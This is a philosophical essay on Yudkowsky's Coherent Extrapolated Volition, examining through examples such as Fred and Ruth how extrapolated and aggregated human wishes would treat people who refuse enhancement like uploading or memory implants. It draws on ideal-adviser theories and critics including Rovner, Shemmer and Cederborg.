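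2. It predicts that this hope will get stronger over the years, even after Fred learns that celestial beings are a myth.
3. It looks at how Fred reached his decision, and finds that he wants to kill Steve because he hates him. The rest is rationalisation.
4. It reduces the hatred in its model. The resulting Fred rejects the murder and is horrified by his earlier self.

Yudkowsky concluded that, at medium distance, killing Steve was not part of Fred's volition. The AI includes Fred's own ideal of himself in the extrapolation and removes a motive that conflicts with it. Yudkowsky used "human" for what people are and "humane" for what, being human, they wish they were. He wanted extrapolated volition to include both.

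Max More also wanted people to improve themselves, but in his Principles he called on them to choose challenge over comfort and never stop improving. Yudkowsky's clause leaves the direction of change to each person. If a man wishes he were more content with a single short life, his model will be more content with it. Fred's dream of becoming pure energy is a comic version of a posthuman ambition, but the example would work just as well if he hoped to become more like his grandmother.

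Familiarity with enhancement affects the measure of distance. Yudkowsky suspected that if people routinely modified themselves, they would regard Fred's change of heart as no more remote than learning where the diamond is. The same extrapolated wish would then count as closer in a society used to editing minds. Distance resembles Yudkowsky's older shock levels in this respect. An Extropian who already agrees with uploading is much closer to wishing for it than most other people are. Someone who refuses uploading has a corresponding advantage, because the refusal is already their present wish and involves no distance at all.

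Yudkowsky's clause also bears on Connie Rosati's objection that theories based on full information identify a person with her present motives, and so cannot properly address what kind of person she should be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replied by treating a person's ideals as part of her motives, which is roughly what Yudkowsky did. Neither settles what happens when someone has two conflicting ideals, such as being more ambitious and being more at peace with her limits. Yudkowsky accepted that uncertainty about whom to become could affect millions of later decisions and so increase spread. In other cases he expected the wish to reduce spread. For example, a person torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if he were nicer.

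### Starting from the present self

Yudkowsky's phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that a person's volition should take account only of the desires and traits that the person would want included. The AI therefore has to determine whether Fred wants a given desire included before using his volition to determine what kind of Friendly AI he would want.

Samantha Atkins had suggested that the vision of a rare, wise individual might be a better goal than the shared one. In his answer Yudkowsky explained that the AI can find out what "wiser" means only by looking at how people judge wisdom. It cannot ask what definition of "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier, because nobody has yet said what flongy is. It can ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster. Call this W₁. It can then ask what definition a version of you who was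 wiser by the standard of W₁ would choose, and call that W₂. The process can continue until

Wₙ₊₁ = Wₙ,

when another round changes nothing. The AI keeps track of the growing distance as it goes. Yudkowsky said that the extrapolation has to climb "from the foothills of your current self".

In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson distinguished idealised agents from extrapolated ones. They defined an idealised agent by its qualities, such as unlimited speed of thought, however it came to have them. An extrapolated agent is what an actual person would become through certain changes or experiences. CEV uses extrapolated agents, so the character a refuser starts with influences the outcome.

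There may be more than one steady state, however. Someone who is both curious and placid might come to define wisdom as understanding more or as needing less, and could go on endorsing either definition indefinitely. The order in which the model learned things might determine which one they reach. In a remark quoted on LessWrong, Yudkowsky said that an AI running on one extrapolated human should act only on the coherent parts, and should keep acceptable options open where there are several end points. *On the limits of idealized values* lists several different ways to idealise a person, including full access to information, vivid imagination and the removal of biases. Yudkowsky combined several of these in one formula, but a person who accepts one need not accept the rest.

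### Whether an enhanced adviser would recommend enhancement

Philosophers had discussed idealised versions of a person long before CEV. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his situation with full, vivid information and no errors of reasoning. Rosati called theories of this type ideal-adviser theories, because in them the idealised version advises the actual person.

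Railton's double "want" avoids the mistake of treating what the improved self wants for itself as a guide to what the actual person needs. As Muehlhauser and Williamson point out, a person who wants to see a film has reason to look up the times, but a fully informed version of that person already knows them and has no wish to look. The improved self therefore has to consider the actual person's situation. A grandmaster can sincerely think that a friend is better off without chess, and a mind with perfect recall can likewise think that an ordinary person is better off without perfect recall. Consulting an enhanced model of someone therefore does not imply that anybody should enhance that person.

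Yudkowsky does not say clearly that his models are advisers of this kind. In the diamond example the distinction makes no difference, because Fred and his better-informed version want the same thing in the same situation. On SL4 Yudkowsky insisted that the AI should determine what extrapolated people would "decide", which he considered more general than what they would "want". But a model could decide on its own behalf or on behalf of the original person. The cheesecake passage, where distant selves warn people alive today, suggests that he had advice in mind.

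The adviser can still be partial. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), the philosopher Yonatan Shemmer noted that John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, a desire that reflects John's interests and not the neighbour's. An improved self also has its own goals, and Railton gave it no standard for setting them aside. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the definition of well-being circular, because being benevolent means promoting someone's well-being. Shemmer also imagines an adviser who undergoes a religious conversion that its information permits but does not require, and who then wants the original person to convert too. Becoming posthuman could have the same effect. The adviser would warmly recommend becoming posthuman, though another equally well-informed version of the same person might not.

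In 1994, Sobel suggested that the ideal self, after experiencing a perfect existence, might see the ordinary self as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that the ordinary self was better off dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson discussed this and three of his other objections. One is that a person has many possible improved selves, who may disagree. The other two concern an adviser who lives through every possible life, forgetting each before the next and remembering them all at the end. The adviser's final outlook might be too different from those lives to judge them fairly, or the process might drive the adviser mad.

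They proposed a parliament, an idea they took from Bostrom. The AI would extrapolate several versions of a person, from different times and along different paths, and let them vote and trade. No member has to live every life, so the objections about amnesia disappear, and voting gives the members a way to settle their differences. They conceded that the parliament has no clear answer to the "better off dead" objection. They also argued that CEV can tolerate some error because it only has to help an AI find out what people value, not define value. That argument covers random mistakes but not a consistent bias towards enhancement, which would remain after the AI had modelled six billion people.

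Two of the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* show how such a lean could arise. One commenter argued that Sobel's adviser would obviously recommend raising the ordinary human to its own level rather than suicide, and that this must be possible because somebody had already done it to create the adviser. The commenter meant to defend the theory, but this is exactly the advice a refuser fears. The argument is also incomplete, since an AI that can calculate what an improved Fred would say may not be able to turn the living Fred into that person, and even if it could, that would not show that he should want it. The other commenter warned that members of a parliament might each argue for whichever life made the original person most like themselves.

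In the same discussion, Yudkowsky answered Sobel by tracing the objection to the way people judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they stand, with losses weighing about 2 to 2.5 times as much as gains. This way of judging is already inconsistent, so the AI would have to replace it with a direct valuation of outcomes. The AI would also give the adviser an accurate model of how the original person experiences life.

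In an invented example, the adviser's life is worth 100, an ordinary life 40 and death 0. An adviser who judges from its own position and doubles losses feels the 60-point fall to ordinary life as −120. If it treats death as neutral because nobody would be left to feel the loss, death looks better. With the correction, it compares the original values of 40 and 0, so it no longer recommends dying. But it still values its own life at 100, so it will go on recommending that kind of life unless the scale also reflects what the person cares about now.

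In the same comment, Yudkowsky offered a better safeguard. A version of him addicted to heroin would think taking heroin was an excellent idea, but he did not want that to count as a reason to give him any. He preferred an adviser that judged possible futures by his current values, including his values about acquiring new desires. By this standard, posthumans' satisfaction with their lives would not by itself show that someone who refused to become posthuman should join them. The standard is harder to reconcile with fifty years of growth, after which the model's values may no longer match the person's current ones. It also does not automatically follow from the idea that preferences determine what is better for someone. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* points out that if the choice itself changes your preferences, you need to know which set should decide, and appealing to what you prefer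 only raises the problem again.

Shemmer suggests a stricter test, under which the improved self may give only advice that it could in principle justify to the actual person or to someone that person has good reason to trust. He argues that such advice can rest only on goals the person has or should have and on information that others can check. An adviser who has come to love vanilla can't offer its taste as a reason to someone who has tasted only chocolate. Similarly, a posthuman couldn't justify advice that depended on what posthuman life feels like from inside.

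This resembles Yudkowsky's measure of distance but is less flexible, since advice that fails the test has no force at all. Shemmer himself illustrates the drawback with a man who hates gay people, and whose improved self lost that prejudice after spending two weeks on an island with a gay companion. Most of us think the man's life would go better if he changed too, but his improved self can't show him anything he has reason to believe, so the rule protects his bigotry as well as it protects anyone's wish to stay human.

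Rosati argued that the ideal adviser may not even be possible. Kurt Norlin (1995), who reviewed her paper, illustrated the argument with a choice between a life of sympathy for others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating either life requires being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that it had no personality left with which to prefer one. Norlin thought Rosati had shown the idea to be troublesome but not impossible, and that her arguments worked only against *full* information. They might not rule out an adviser who knew everything the actual person was capable of knowing. By that measure, her objection applies to giving the person extra neurons, but not to supposing that they "knew more" or had an extra week to think.

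### Ruth and the memory implant

Suppose a woman called Ruth refuses an implant that would let her remember everything. She falsely believes that it causes seizures. She has never compared it with the alternatives and is sticking with what she knows. She also values a life in which people forget things.

| Ruth's reason | Clause that tests it | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| The implant causes seizures | "Knew more" | It disappears, at short distance |
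| She hasn't compared the alternatives | "Thought faster" | A comparison replaces it and may go either way |
| She values a life with forgetting | "Were more the people we wished we were" | It stays unless she would disown it |

Ruth is mistaken about the seizures, as in the box A example, and would agree at once if she saw the evidence. With time to think, she may accept the implant, prefer a good diary, or find new reasons to refuse. Neither clause removes her attachment to forgetting, because that attachment is not a mistake of fact or a failure to think things through.

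Whether her attachment to forgetting survives the third clause depends on why she has it. If forgetting helps her forgive people, and she wishes she were more forgiving, the AI will strengthen this reason in its model. If she likes forgetting because it spares her from facing how she treated her sister, and she wishes she were more honest with herself, the AI may remove this reason, as it did Fred's hatred. The AI is not allowed to treat her attachment as a defect merely because a cleverer person would lack it.

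A model of Ruth with more neurons may already remember far more than she does, so the AI would be asking someone with something like the implant whether it is worth having. To judge the implant more fairly, the AI could extend her reasoning but not her memory. It would still have to predict what perfect recall feels like without creating anyone who feels it, because Yudkowsky did not want the models to be conscious. He conceded that this requirement might limit accuracy or introduce systematic biases. In his later comment, he still had no good idea how an adviser could have values about experiences without having experiences.

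Suppose Ruth adds that she does not want anyone to work out her wishes by consulting a cleverer woman with perfect recall. Yudkowsky said the fourth clause lets people keep some of their desires and traits out of the calculation. He didn't say whether they can also reject a method of improvement, though the words "as we wish that extrapolated" seem broad enough to allow this.

It matters which Ruth the AI asks. If it asks the present one, it leaves out the extra neurons and gives the model only better information and more time. If it asks the improved one, her objection may disappear before it has any effect. Yudkowsky's wording supports both readings. "Does Fred want this desire included" sounds like a question for Fred as he is, and it comes early. But Yudkowsky also wrote of what a person "would want" included, required the result to be consistent under reflection, and had the AI add knowledge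 and speed before it asked what counts as wisdom. He was also willing to try another order of evaluation if the first produced nothing coherent. On balance, he seems to have meant the improved person. He said that a person's immediate decision "does count for something", but that a future self's predictable horror may outweigh it.

An AI could respect Ruth's wish more fully by making the changes one at a time. It would first correct her belief about seizures and explain what extrapolation involves, then ask the slightly better-informed Ruth whether it may add neurons. This would stay closer to the present Ruth than asking a fully idealised version of her, and the results in the diamond and banana examples would not change. But Shemmer's bigot could refuse at the same point, and the AI's model of him would still include his hatred.

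## How the proposal combines people, and what happens to a refusal

Under CEV, the AI would combine Ruth's idealised wishes with those of about six billion other people. In principle, it could give her the implant because enough of the others' idealised selves wanted everyone to have one, even if her own still refused.

Yudkowsky mentioned a case of this kind, in which everyone might "be uploaded whether they like it or not". He thought any future better than the present was bound to horrify people today in some way, much as the America of 2000 would have shocked most abolitionists of 1800, and he gave this as one example. He was not predicting it, but the procedure has no step that forbids it, and he declined to add one when a reader objected.

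### Growing up together

The clause "had grown up farther together" means that the AI should not model each person in isolation, as if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell. People predictably influence each other, so the AI has to model that influence, partly for accuracy and partly because social life helps make people nicer. Yudkowsky let the AI ignore influences people would not think worth including, such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. He admitted that social life is probably impossible to predict in detail, but said the same of a single mind. The AI would rely on what it could predict and calculate the spread of the rest.

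Suppose Ruth's attachment to forgetting comes from a small community that believes in forgiving and forgetting. A model of Ruth might lose that attachment if it grew up alone in a cell, but keep it if it grew up among her neighbours. But the models grow up with all of humankind, and most of the people they meet would be cleverer than anyone alive today. Small groups often lose their languages and customs to larger ones without anybody refuting them. The filter on bad influences protects Ruth's community only if people would regard the larger group's influence as bad. More had wanted room for strict communities within an open society, but nothing in Yudkowsky's outline keeps a community apart from the rest while the AI extrapolates it.

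Readers often asked how the AI would force people's wishes to agree. Yudkowsky answered that it would not, and that humankind might turn out to have no common wish. He did expect some agreement. In his example, the wishes of Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other cancel out, but those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who each love everyone, add up like the light in a laser, a comparison he had already used in 2001. He also expected disagreements to shrink where they come from factual errors, poor reasoning or impulses that people wish were weaker.

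Hibbard found it hard to imagine one collective volition that held across the whole range of possible futures the AI would predict. Enhancement is also a hard case for Yudkowsky's optimism. Some people refuse it because they have their facts wrong, and they may change their minds. But a wish to stay human is not a form of hatred and is not aimed at anyone, so there is no opposing wish to cancel it, and better information need not weaken it.

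### Coherence and influence

Yudkowsky used "coherence" to mean strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, as long as those wishes are clear and predictable on the point at issue and no strong disagreement counters them. Coherence rises as more people agree, and as they support the wish with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. Disagreement reduces it, though muddled disagreement counts for less. He said this was not a simple majority vote, since a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humankind might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%.

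Yudkowsky used "influence" to mean whatever the AI does in pursuit of the goals on which people's wishes cohere. Preventing one particular outcome takes far less influence than steering everybody into one, because it closes off one future rather than nearly all of them. He therefore wanted the AI to require less agreement for a "no" than for a "yes", and to make agreement easier to counter than to create.

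Distance widens the gap because it weakens positive wishes faster than warnings, as with the cheesecake. Distant selves who loved being uploads could perhaps stop people from destroying the technology, but they could not make Ruth use it.

The rule about influence partly blocks any attempt to get round this by describing compulsory uploading as the prevention of deaths. Yudkowsky said that the narrower the set of futures people want to avoid, the less agreement they need. The set of futures in which at least one person stays biological and eventually dies is enormous, so ruling them all out would take a lot of agreement under any description. However, he did not explain how to measure the breadth of a set of futures, and dividing them up differently could change how much agreement is needed.

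Hibbard noticed that Yudkowsky's proposal resembles his own, which gives unhappiness more weight than happiness. But the two would treat someone who refuses differently. If Ruth would be perfectly content after a forced upload, Hibbard's scheme seems to count her contentment in favour of uploading her. Under Yudkowsky's, her objection counts against the upload beforehand, if her extrapolated self still objects.

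### A calculation with a hundred people

Yudkowsky gave no formula for combining these quantities. The numbers and rule below are invented to illustrate how the parts could work together.

A hundred people consider a plan to upload everyone, willing or not. Seventy would favour it with a strength of 1, twenty oppose it with a strength of 3, and ten are indifferent. Support counts in full at short distance, half at medium distance and a fifth at long distance. Opposition always counts in full. The plan goes ahead if total support exceeds total opposition.

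Suppose first that the seventy would favour the plan only at long distance, for reasons that they could not understand today. Then

support = 70 × 1 × 0.2 = 14,

opposition = 20 × 3 = 60,

and the twenty block it easily.

Now suppose that the seventy would agree as soon as somebody explained the plan to them, and that eighteen of the twenty opponents would change their minds at medium distance, after long education and argument. These eighteen then favour it with a strength of 1, discounted by half. The result is

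support = (70 × 1 × 1) + (18 × 1 × 0.5) = 79,

opposition = 2 × 3 = 6,

and the plan passes.

| Distance of the 70 supporters | The 20 opponents | Support | Opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | All still refuse | 14 | 60 | Blocked |
| Medium | All still refuse | 35 | 60 | Blocked |
| Medium | All still refuse, but are muddled (strength 1.5) | 35 | 30 | Passes |
| Short | All still refuse | 70 | 60 | Passes |
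| Short | 18 change their minds at medium distance | 79 | 6 | Passes |

An opponent who changes sides takes 3 from the opposition and adds something to the support, so even long-distance support can win. If the seventy favour the plan only at long distance and fifteen of the opponents come to favour it at long distance too, the plan passes by 17 to 15. The extra weight on opposition protects the twenty only as long as their extrapolated selves keep refusing. In the last row, eighteen living people are still saying no when the AI starts to upload them, because they have not had the years of argument they would have needed to agree.

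Many people who refuse may have muddled wishes in Yudkowsky's sense, since plenty of people may want neither to die nor to accept the only way to avoid dying. One example is someone who rejects uploading but would be indignant at dying of a disease that uploading could have saved her from.

The outcome also depends a good deal on how far the AI extrapolates. Yudkowsky said he would accept an instruction to go far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to agree with each other without conflicting with "long-distance vetoes". If this failed, the AI could try evaluating the wishes in one other order and then give up. An AI that keeps going until people agree will tend to stop once dissenters have dropped their objections. In the example, the eighteen still object at short distance but no longer do at medium distance. The vetoes would help them only if their distant selves went back to refusing.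 Elsewhere in the essay he imagined extrapolating to medium distance against "muddled short-distance opposition", which suggests that a clear refusal might stand for longer, but he did not promise this.

The AI might not model Ruth separately. Yudkowsky was trying to extrapolate a population, and thought that most fine details of individuals might only add to the spread or match too few other people to be worth extrapolating. His example was an approximation giving 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something. That may be accurate enough for a vote, but it would not identify the roughly one-fifth of people who would not agree, or their reasons.

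These rules do not favour enhancement itself. If seventy people mildly wanted to ban uploading and twenty badly wanted to upload, the ban would fail by the same calculation. The rules also make a voluntary scheme easier to pass than a compulsory one, since people who refuse uploading for themselves may not mind if others choose it. But Yudkowsky gave no rule for choosing between two plans that both pass, so the compulsory plan in the last row does not fail merely because a voluntary one would suffice.

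### Demoted after two days

Yudkowsky changed his mind about the rules on coherence and influence within two days, and left both the rules and his change of mind in the essay. He wrote that he had been confusing a procedure for finding out what people want with a pleasant society for them to live in, and that the rules belonged to the society.

Yudkowsky worried about inertia. If a determined minority could block any change, wiser people might be unable to remove a mistake in the programmers' first design. He was willing to have people compromise over ordinary rules, but not over the rules for making rules, because they would then have to compromise even on how to stop compromising. A strong enough win might have to allow a complete rewrite of the initial dynamic. He therefore demoted the rules to features that a later system might adopt, and allowed them in the initial dynamic only if they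 did not get in the way of such rewriting.

This revision removed most of a refuser's protection against the majority. In the example, twenty people can block seventy because their opposition counts fully and the support does not. After the revision, the AI might start without that weighting, and its successor would have it only if extrapolated humankind chose to include it. A majority that wants to override a minority has little reason to adopt a rule that would stop it. But people in the majority on uploading may be in the minority on something else, which would give them a reason to want such a rule for everyone.

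Although Yudkowsky had said that coherence was not a majority vote, he wrote mostly of majorities when he discussed dissenters later in the essay. In one case, 80% of people are still selfish after extrapolation. They might vote to exclude the other 20% from the next version of the procedure, or to make sure that the 20% grew up selfish too. He called this "a real possibility". Under the original rules, strong and clear objections from a fifth of humankind might well have prevented it.

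In answering Samantha Atkins, Yudkowsky said that he strongly disliked the idea of giving wiser and kinder people more weight, because it smacked of disenfranchisement. If the programmers chose the standard of wisdom, he argued, they would be taking over the world by proxy. So the people building the AI may not discount refusers as unwise, though a majority of extrapolated people still could.

A later version of CEV, published on Arbital in 2016, replaced these rules with a parliament in which extrapolated delegates negotiate and vote. Thomas Cederborg described a serious flaw in it in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, and the Arbital page now has a note accepting his point. If the delegates in Bostrom's original parliament fail to agree, one of them is chosen at random as dictator. This gives great power to any delegate who sincerely wants to make others miserable,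 because the rest will concede a lot to avoid even a small risk of that delegate ruling. A small group that wanted refusers to suffer could bargain for that suffering. Under the 2004 rules, the same group would have had to overcome the refusers' strong opposition.

### Why not start with individuals

Ruth would be safer, it seems, if the AI simply extrapolated each person separately and let each volition govern that person's own life. Yudkowsky raised this alternative himself and asked why anyone should risk "a tyranny of the extrapolated majority". His answer went roughly like this:

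1. Any design needs rules about who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect each other.
2. If each person's volition governs only that person's affairs, no number of volitions together can change those rules.
3. The programmers would therefore have to get the rules right at the first attempt, for all time.
4. In a collective design, people can change the rules, and can adopt an individual design if they want one.
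5. So it is safer to start with a collective design, even if an individual one is where things should end up.

In his example, the programmers would start with the humans alive today and let them decide whether chimpanzees should become citizens too.

The choice between an individual and a collective design is less one-sided than this argument makes it seem. Programmers could let an individual design be amended if, say, 95% of people agreed. That would make it partly collective, but Ruth would risk much less than under a procedure that is collective from the start. A collective design can also lock people in. Once the 80% have excluded the 20%, the 20% cannot vote themselves back in, and a woman uploaded by force cannot go back and choose to stay as she was. Yudkowsky kept humankind's options open partly by allowing the majority to close off the options of minorities.

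An individual design poses its own dangers to a refuser. *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, a later scheme, would give every human an AI advocate. Cederborg's comment on it considers an ordinary man called Steve. Some people have wishes about Steve, so many clever AIs would have them too, and if one of those AIs wanted to hurt him, only rules written by humans would protect him. This supports the third step of Yudkowsky's argument, since the programmers would have only one chance to get those rules right.

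In 2005, Russell Wallace proposed a middle way on SL4, an escape clause for anyone who did not want to follow the path the rest had taken. Michael Wilson (2005), in *Re: Extrapolated volition*, replied that this amounted to Wallace's own rival proposal, domain protection, with everybody starting in the same domain. He added that if the clause was a good idea, extrapolated humankind would in theory include it. This assumes that a majority would see the value of a clause that only a minority needs. Wilson was not entirely confident that the clause would be included, because he thought the outcome would depend on the starting conditions far more than Yudkowsky might like. He also remarked that people on SL4 were "such devoted individualists" that they recoiled from the word "collective".

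### Infants

Yudkowsky's most troubling example is a six-month-old baby, which has no wish to become an adult human. Only its genes and its parents' wishes push it toward that outcome. If the AI extrapolated only the baby's own volition, it might turn the baby into a "super-infant" with vast abilities and no human outlook. People with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease might likewise be unable to want what other people would consider a rescue.

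An individual start would settle the question in advance, because nothing outside the infant would count unless the infant's extrapolated volition included it. A collective start would let people decide later. They might let super-infants go their own way, or they might define a range of acceptable minds and require every other mind to grow into it, so that a six-year-old would have to develop the mind of an eighteen-year-old before choosing how to develop further. Yudkowsky thought that diverting babies from becoming human would be following philosophy "off a cliff", but he allowed that future people might disagree and call him a bastard.

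This argument is convincing for babies, but it sets a dangerous precedent for adults who refuse enhancement. A majority that can require a child to grow up could also raise the minimum and treat today's adults as children. The idea would have seemed plausible on the Extropians list, where in 1998 Yudkowsky had written of humans living on as software "until we grow up". There is good reason to treat the two cases differently, since a baby has no view about growing up, whereas Ruth knows roughly what she is refusing, and her refusal may survive extrapolation. But the essay does not limit the majority's power to minds that have never been able to choose. More's phrase "mature, sound minds" had also left room for treating adults as children.

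### Rovner's objection

Two passages in the essay made Christian Rovner uncomfortable. In one, 80% of people disenfranchise the other 20%. In the other, Yudkowsky imagined learning that he was among the 5% of people whose philosophies work out to pure libertarianism, and that he had thrown away his one chance to free humanity. Yudkowsky responded "the hell with it", since this would still be better than being dead.

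Yudkowsky thought Rovner was uneasy because Rovner believed in inalienable rights, which hold whatever anyone thinks of them, and CEV would put them to a vote. He argued that an AI can find out about such a right only by asking the people who believe in it, so if most extrapolated people do not believe in it, the majority might win. Rovner said he did not see how this conclusion followed, and he was right, because even if an AI must learn about rights from people, it need not count how many believe in them.

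Yudkowsky then asked whether, if a small minority believed in a right, Rovner would want that belief to have power over him. "Not over me, but over themselves," Rovner replied, which is all that someone who refuses enhancement needs. Yudkowsky pointed out that this would be an individual design and returned to his argument that such a design could never become collective. Rovner, who had by now decided he was a pure libertarian, protested that he did not impose his libertarianism on anyone. Yudkowsky asked him to go one step further and not impose it on humankind, writing that either humankind or the programmers have the power to decide.

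This treats a right to be left alone as if it were another way of ruling people. The right does restrict people, as Rovner accepted when he agreed that they would have to live in a society where they could not impose their will on others. That restriction is a heavy one for parents who want to keep a baby on course to become human, but a very light one for someone who merely thinks Ruth should have a better memory.

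Yudkowsky conceded that if libertarianism was correct, he was wrong to design a procedure that allowed coercion. He guessed that the system people chose next would have a Bill of Rights, possibly one that bound all later generations. But he would not write it himself, because he thought that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. Taken literally, this means any one of the ten has at best a 70% chance of being right. That is a strong argument against a list of ten, but a weaker one against a single clause forbidding the AI to alter adults who object. The most he would offer Rovner was a Last Judge, who could stop a terrible outcome but not add a right.

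Yudkowsky's reply reflected a wish to keep his own politics out of the AI, including politics he had shared with many Extropians, rather than any faith in majorities. In May 2003, he had written on the SL4 mailing list that there is "no divine right of democracy" and that democracy gives people an illusion of infallibility. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he listed both libertarianism and socialism among the good ideas that programmers should not build in.

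Philip Sutton asked what would happen if someone disagreed with the result. Yudkowsky answered that CEV has no moral authority and that he would not be obliged to change his own opinion to match it. He also thought the AI would hurt people by arguing with them or even displaying its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. Ruth could therefore keep disagreeing indefinitely. But in ordinary life, as Yudkowsky had said of Fred, a person's refusal is final once he has heard the argument. Under CEV, Ruth's extrapolated self might lose that argument, or be outvoted, without anyone presenting the argument to her.

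### From consent to a share in the decision

Yudkowsky told Rovner that he used to be a "protected memory" libertarian, who ruled out even the smallest touch without consent. In an operating system, protected memory stops one program from interfering with another's memory. His earlier messages support this account. In a draft that list members were discussing in September 2000, Yudkowsky required a Friendly AI to avoid "destruction or modification of any sentient without that sentient's permission". Ken, a list member, objected that anyone who tells him something new has modified him, and that an AI could not get his informed consent to hear a fact without first telling him the fact.

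The Sysop was supposed to enforce that kind of protection. In August 2001 Brian Atkins assured a sceptic on the Extropians list that nobody living under the Sysop would have to modify their mind. Yudkowsky had said in March that nearly all matter in the solar system would contain the Sysop's machinery, but that unmodified biological bodies probably wouldn't need to.

Some Extropians wanted more freedom than this. Gordon Worley (2001), in *Sysop vs. Liberty*, complained that the Sysop would stop him doing as he liked with computing matter that his own nanobots had made. He would rather live free and risk destruction than live safely in a cage. People who planned to stay unenhanced, the "pedestrians" of the 2001 design, had less reason to complain, because a rule against altering anyone without consent gave them what they most needed.

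By 2004, Yudkowsky no longer thought that every effect without consent was unbearable. He told Rovner that removing them all would also remove much of human nature, including some of the good parts. He advised humankind to take things slowly after the Singularity and called himself a "neanderthal conservative". So he gave up the rule that protected people who want to stay human partly because he had become more careful about human nature. His reason is a good argument against banning every unwanted influence, as Ken's puzzle had already shown, but a much weaker one against banning the rebuilding of people's bodies and minds over their objections.

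Cederborg later generalised Rovner's worry. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), he argued that the problem lies in the idea of an AI that does what a group wants. He wrote in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that a person has no meaningful influence over which preferences about her such an AI adopts. Under CEV, someone who refuses does have some influence, since the AI starts from her wishes along with everyone else's. But she is one of six billion people, whereas under the 2001 proposal her wishes alone would have decided what happened to her own body.

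In More's last version of the Principles, each individual decides whether to change or to stay the same. Yudkowsky wanted to "keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny", which is self-direction for the species as a whole. Extrapolated humankind could hand the choice back to individuals, and may well do so, since most people care about controlling their own bodies. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want only emergency help from CEV and room to grow up, not a machine that decided their futures for them.

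He also expected direct voting to replace extrapolation eventually, once people are wise, experienced and intelligent enough for their decisions to match their volitions. Ruth would already qualify to vote directly on questions where her extrapolated self agrees with her. On the others, she would have to wait until she had learned and grown enough to agree with her extrapolated self. If that takes more intelligence than an unenhanced person can have, she could get a direct vote only by accepting the kind of change she had refused.

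## What the author tried to leave out, and what remained

Yudkowsky did not write a rule into the AI's code to protect Ruth from changes she didn't want, or one telling the AI to abolish ageing, though he would have liked the second rule much more. He left both out because he thought the people who happen to build the first superintelligence are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no more say than anyone else.

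Yudkowsky accepted that programmers would still have some influence. They have to start with some definition of volition, and he acknowledged that different reasonable definitions might lead to different end states, each best by its own standard. Leaving the decisions to humankind is also a choice the programmers make. He wanted to confine the programmers to technical choices that gave nobody a reason to fight. If the future turned out to depend on the program's initial random numbers, he joked, he would roll thirteen dice to pick them and then auction the dice on eBay.

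### A procedure that can replace itself

The initial dynamic is the procedure the programmers start the AI with. It has to work well enough to answer a question that Yudkowsky put in increasingly general forms. The AI could work out what procedure for extrapolating volitions people would want, or what the code of a Friendly AI should look like. Most generally, it could look for "a piece of code that humanity wants to run". He thought the result might be a constitution, a legislative procedure or even a god.

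The AI could also shut down for either of two reasons. If people's wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory to extrapolate, he wanted it to leave the problem open and call a programmer, or switch itself off in a controlled way, rather than guess. It should also stop if the extrapolation worked and showed that people did not want it. In one of his examples, the AI learns to predict human judgments and then finds that people would object to predictions by a machine without an immortal soul.

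The first procedure still chooses its own replacement. If it consults versions of people with extra neurons, those versions decide whether the next procedure should do the same. Let *b* be the first procedure's lean towards enhancement, and suppose that each rewrite multiplies it by *r*. After *n* rewrites the lean is

*b* × *r*ⁿ.

If half the lean survives each time the AI rewrites itself (*r* = ½), an eighth remains after three rewrites, but if all of it survives (*r* = 1), the lean never shrinks. Yudkowsky hoped that a satisfactory start would lead to something better, but he gave no argument that the lean would shrink. His remark about different end states leaves open the possibility that it would not.

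Shutting down is also risky. If CEV did so because people wanted no superintelligence, another team could still build one that killed them. Hibbard asked how an AI that declined to act would stop anyone else from building a superintelligence by other means. Yudkowsky himself thought that a careless project would probably build one. He wrote that the Earth was currently "scheduled to vanish in a puff of tiny smiley faces", because of an AI trained to make humans smile.

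### What he refused to write in

Yudkowsky used a little algebra to argue against giving the AI a list of moral principles. Suppose that what people care about is the sum of 245 drives:

*U* = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*₂₄₅.

Yudkowsky imagined a team of programmers who pick ten of 245 human values and transfer them to an AI, somewhat inaccurately. The AI gives no weight to the other 235, so it will sacrifice any of them for the slightest gain on the ten. He cited "With Folded Hands", a 1947 story by Jack Williamson in which robots protect people from harm and leave them no freedom. Programmers who listed long life and high intelligence would lose everything they had forgotten to list, as would programmers who listed a natural lifespan and an unaltered body.

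This is a good reason not to replace human values with a short list, but a weaker reason not to add one prohibition to CEV, because the AI would still base everything else on people's wishes. He gave Rovner two other objections to a bill of rights, that he would get some of the rights wrong and that writing any of them in would amount to taking over the world.

He also left out the features of a "Nice Place to Live", his name for the world that CEV might provide if people chose to go on living under it. He suggested that such a world should have a small set of background rules, more like laws of nature than laws passed by a parliament, and that the AI should not try to perfect every detail of each person's life. People should be able to understand the rules, predict their effects and learn all of them in a reasonable time.

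He gave seven reasons for keeping these features out of the initial dynamic. Several were engineering concerns, such as added complexity and the difficulty of removing a wrong guess later. He also pointed out that the features matter only if people want to live inside CEV, and that any decent procedure should derive them on its own. His last reason was that they were too much fun to speculate about.

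Ruth would probably have liked this world, because an AI that keeps to a few fixed rules and doesn't try to perfect her life has little reason to perfect her memory. Yudkowsky left out the features he favoured even where they would have protected people who refuse enhancement, which is some evidence that he was not using neutrality to disguise his own hopes.

The limit to "emergency first aid" was Yudkowsky's guess about what people would want from CEV, not one of these safeguards. Such a limited task would also be easier to calculate, because an AI might need only a rough statistical picture of people's wishes to determine that it should prevent a catastrophe. But he did not instruct the AI to stop there, so it would do more if extrapolated humankind wanted it to.

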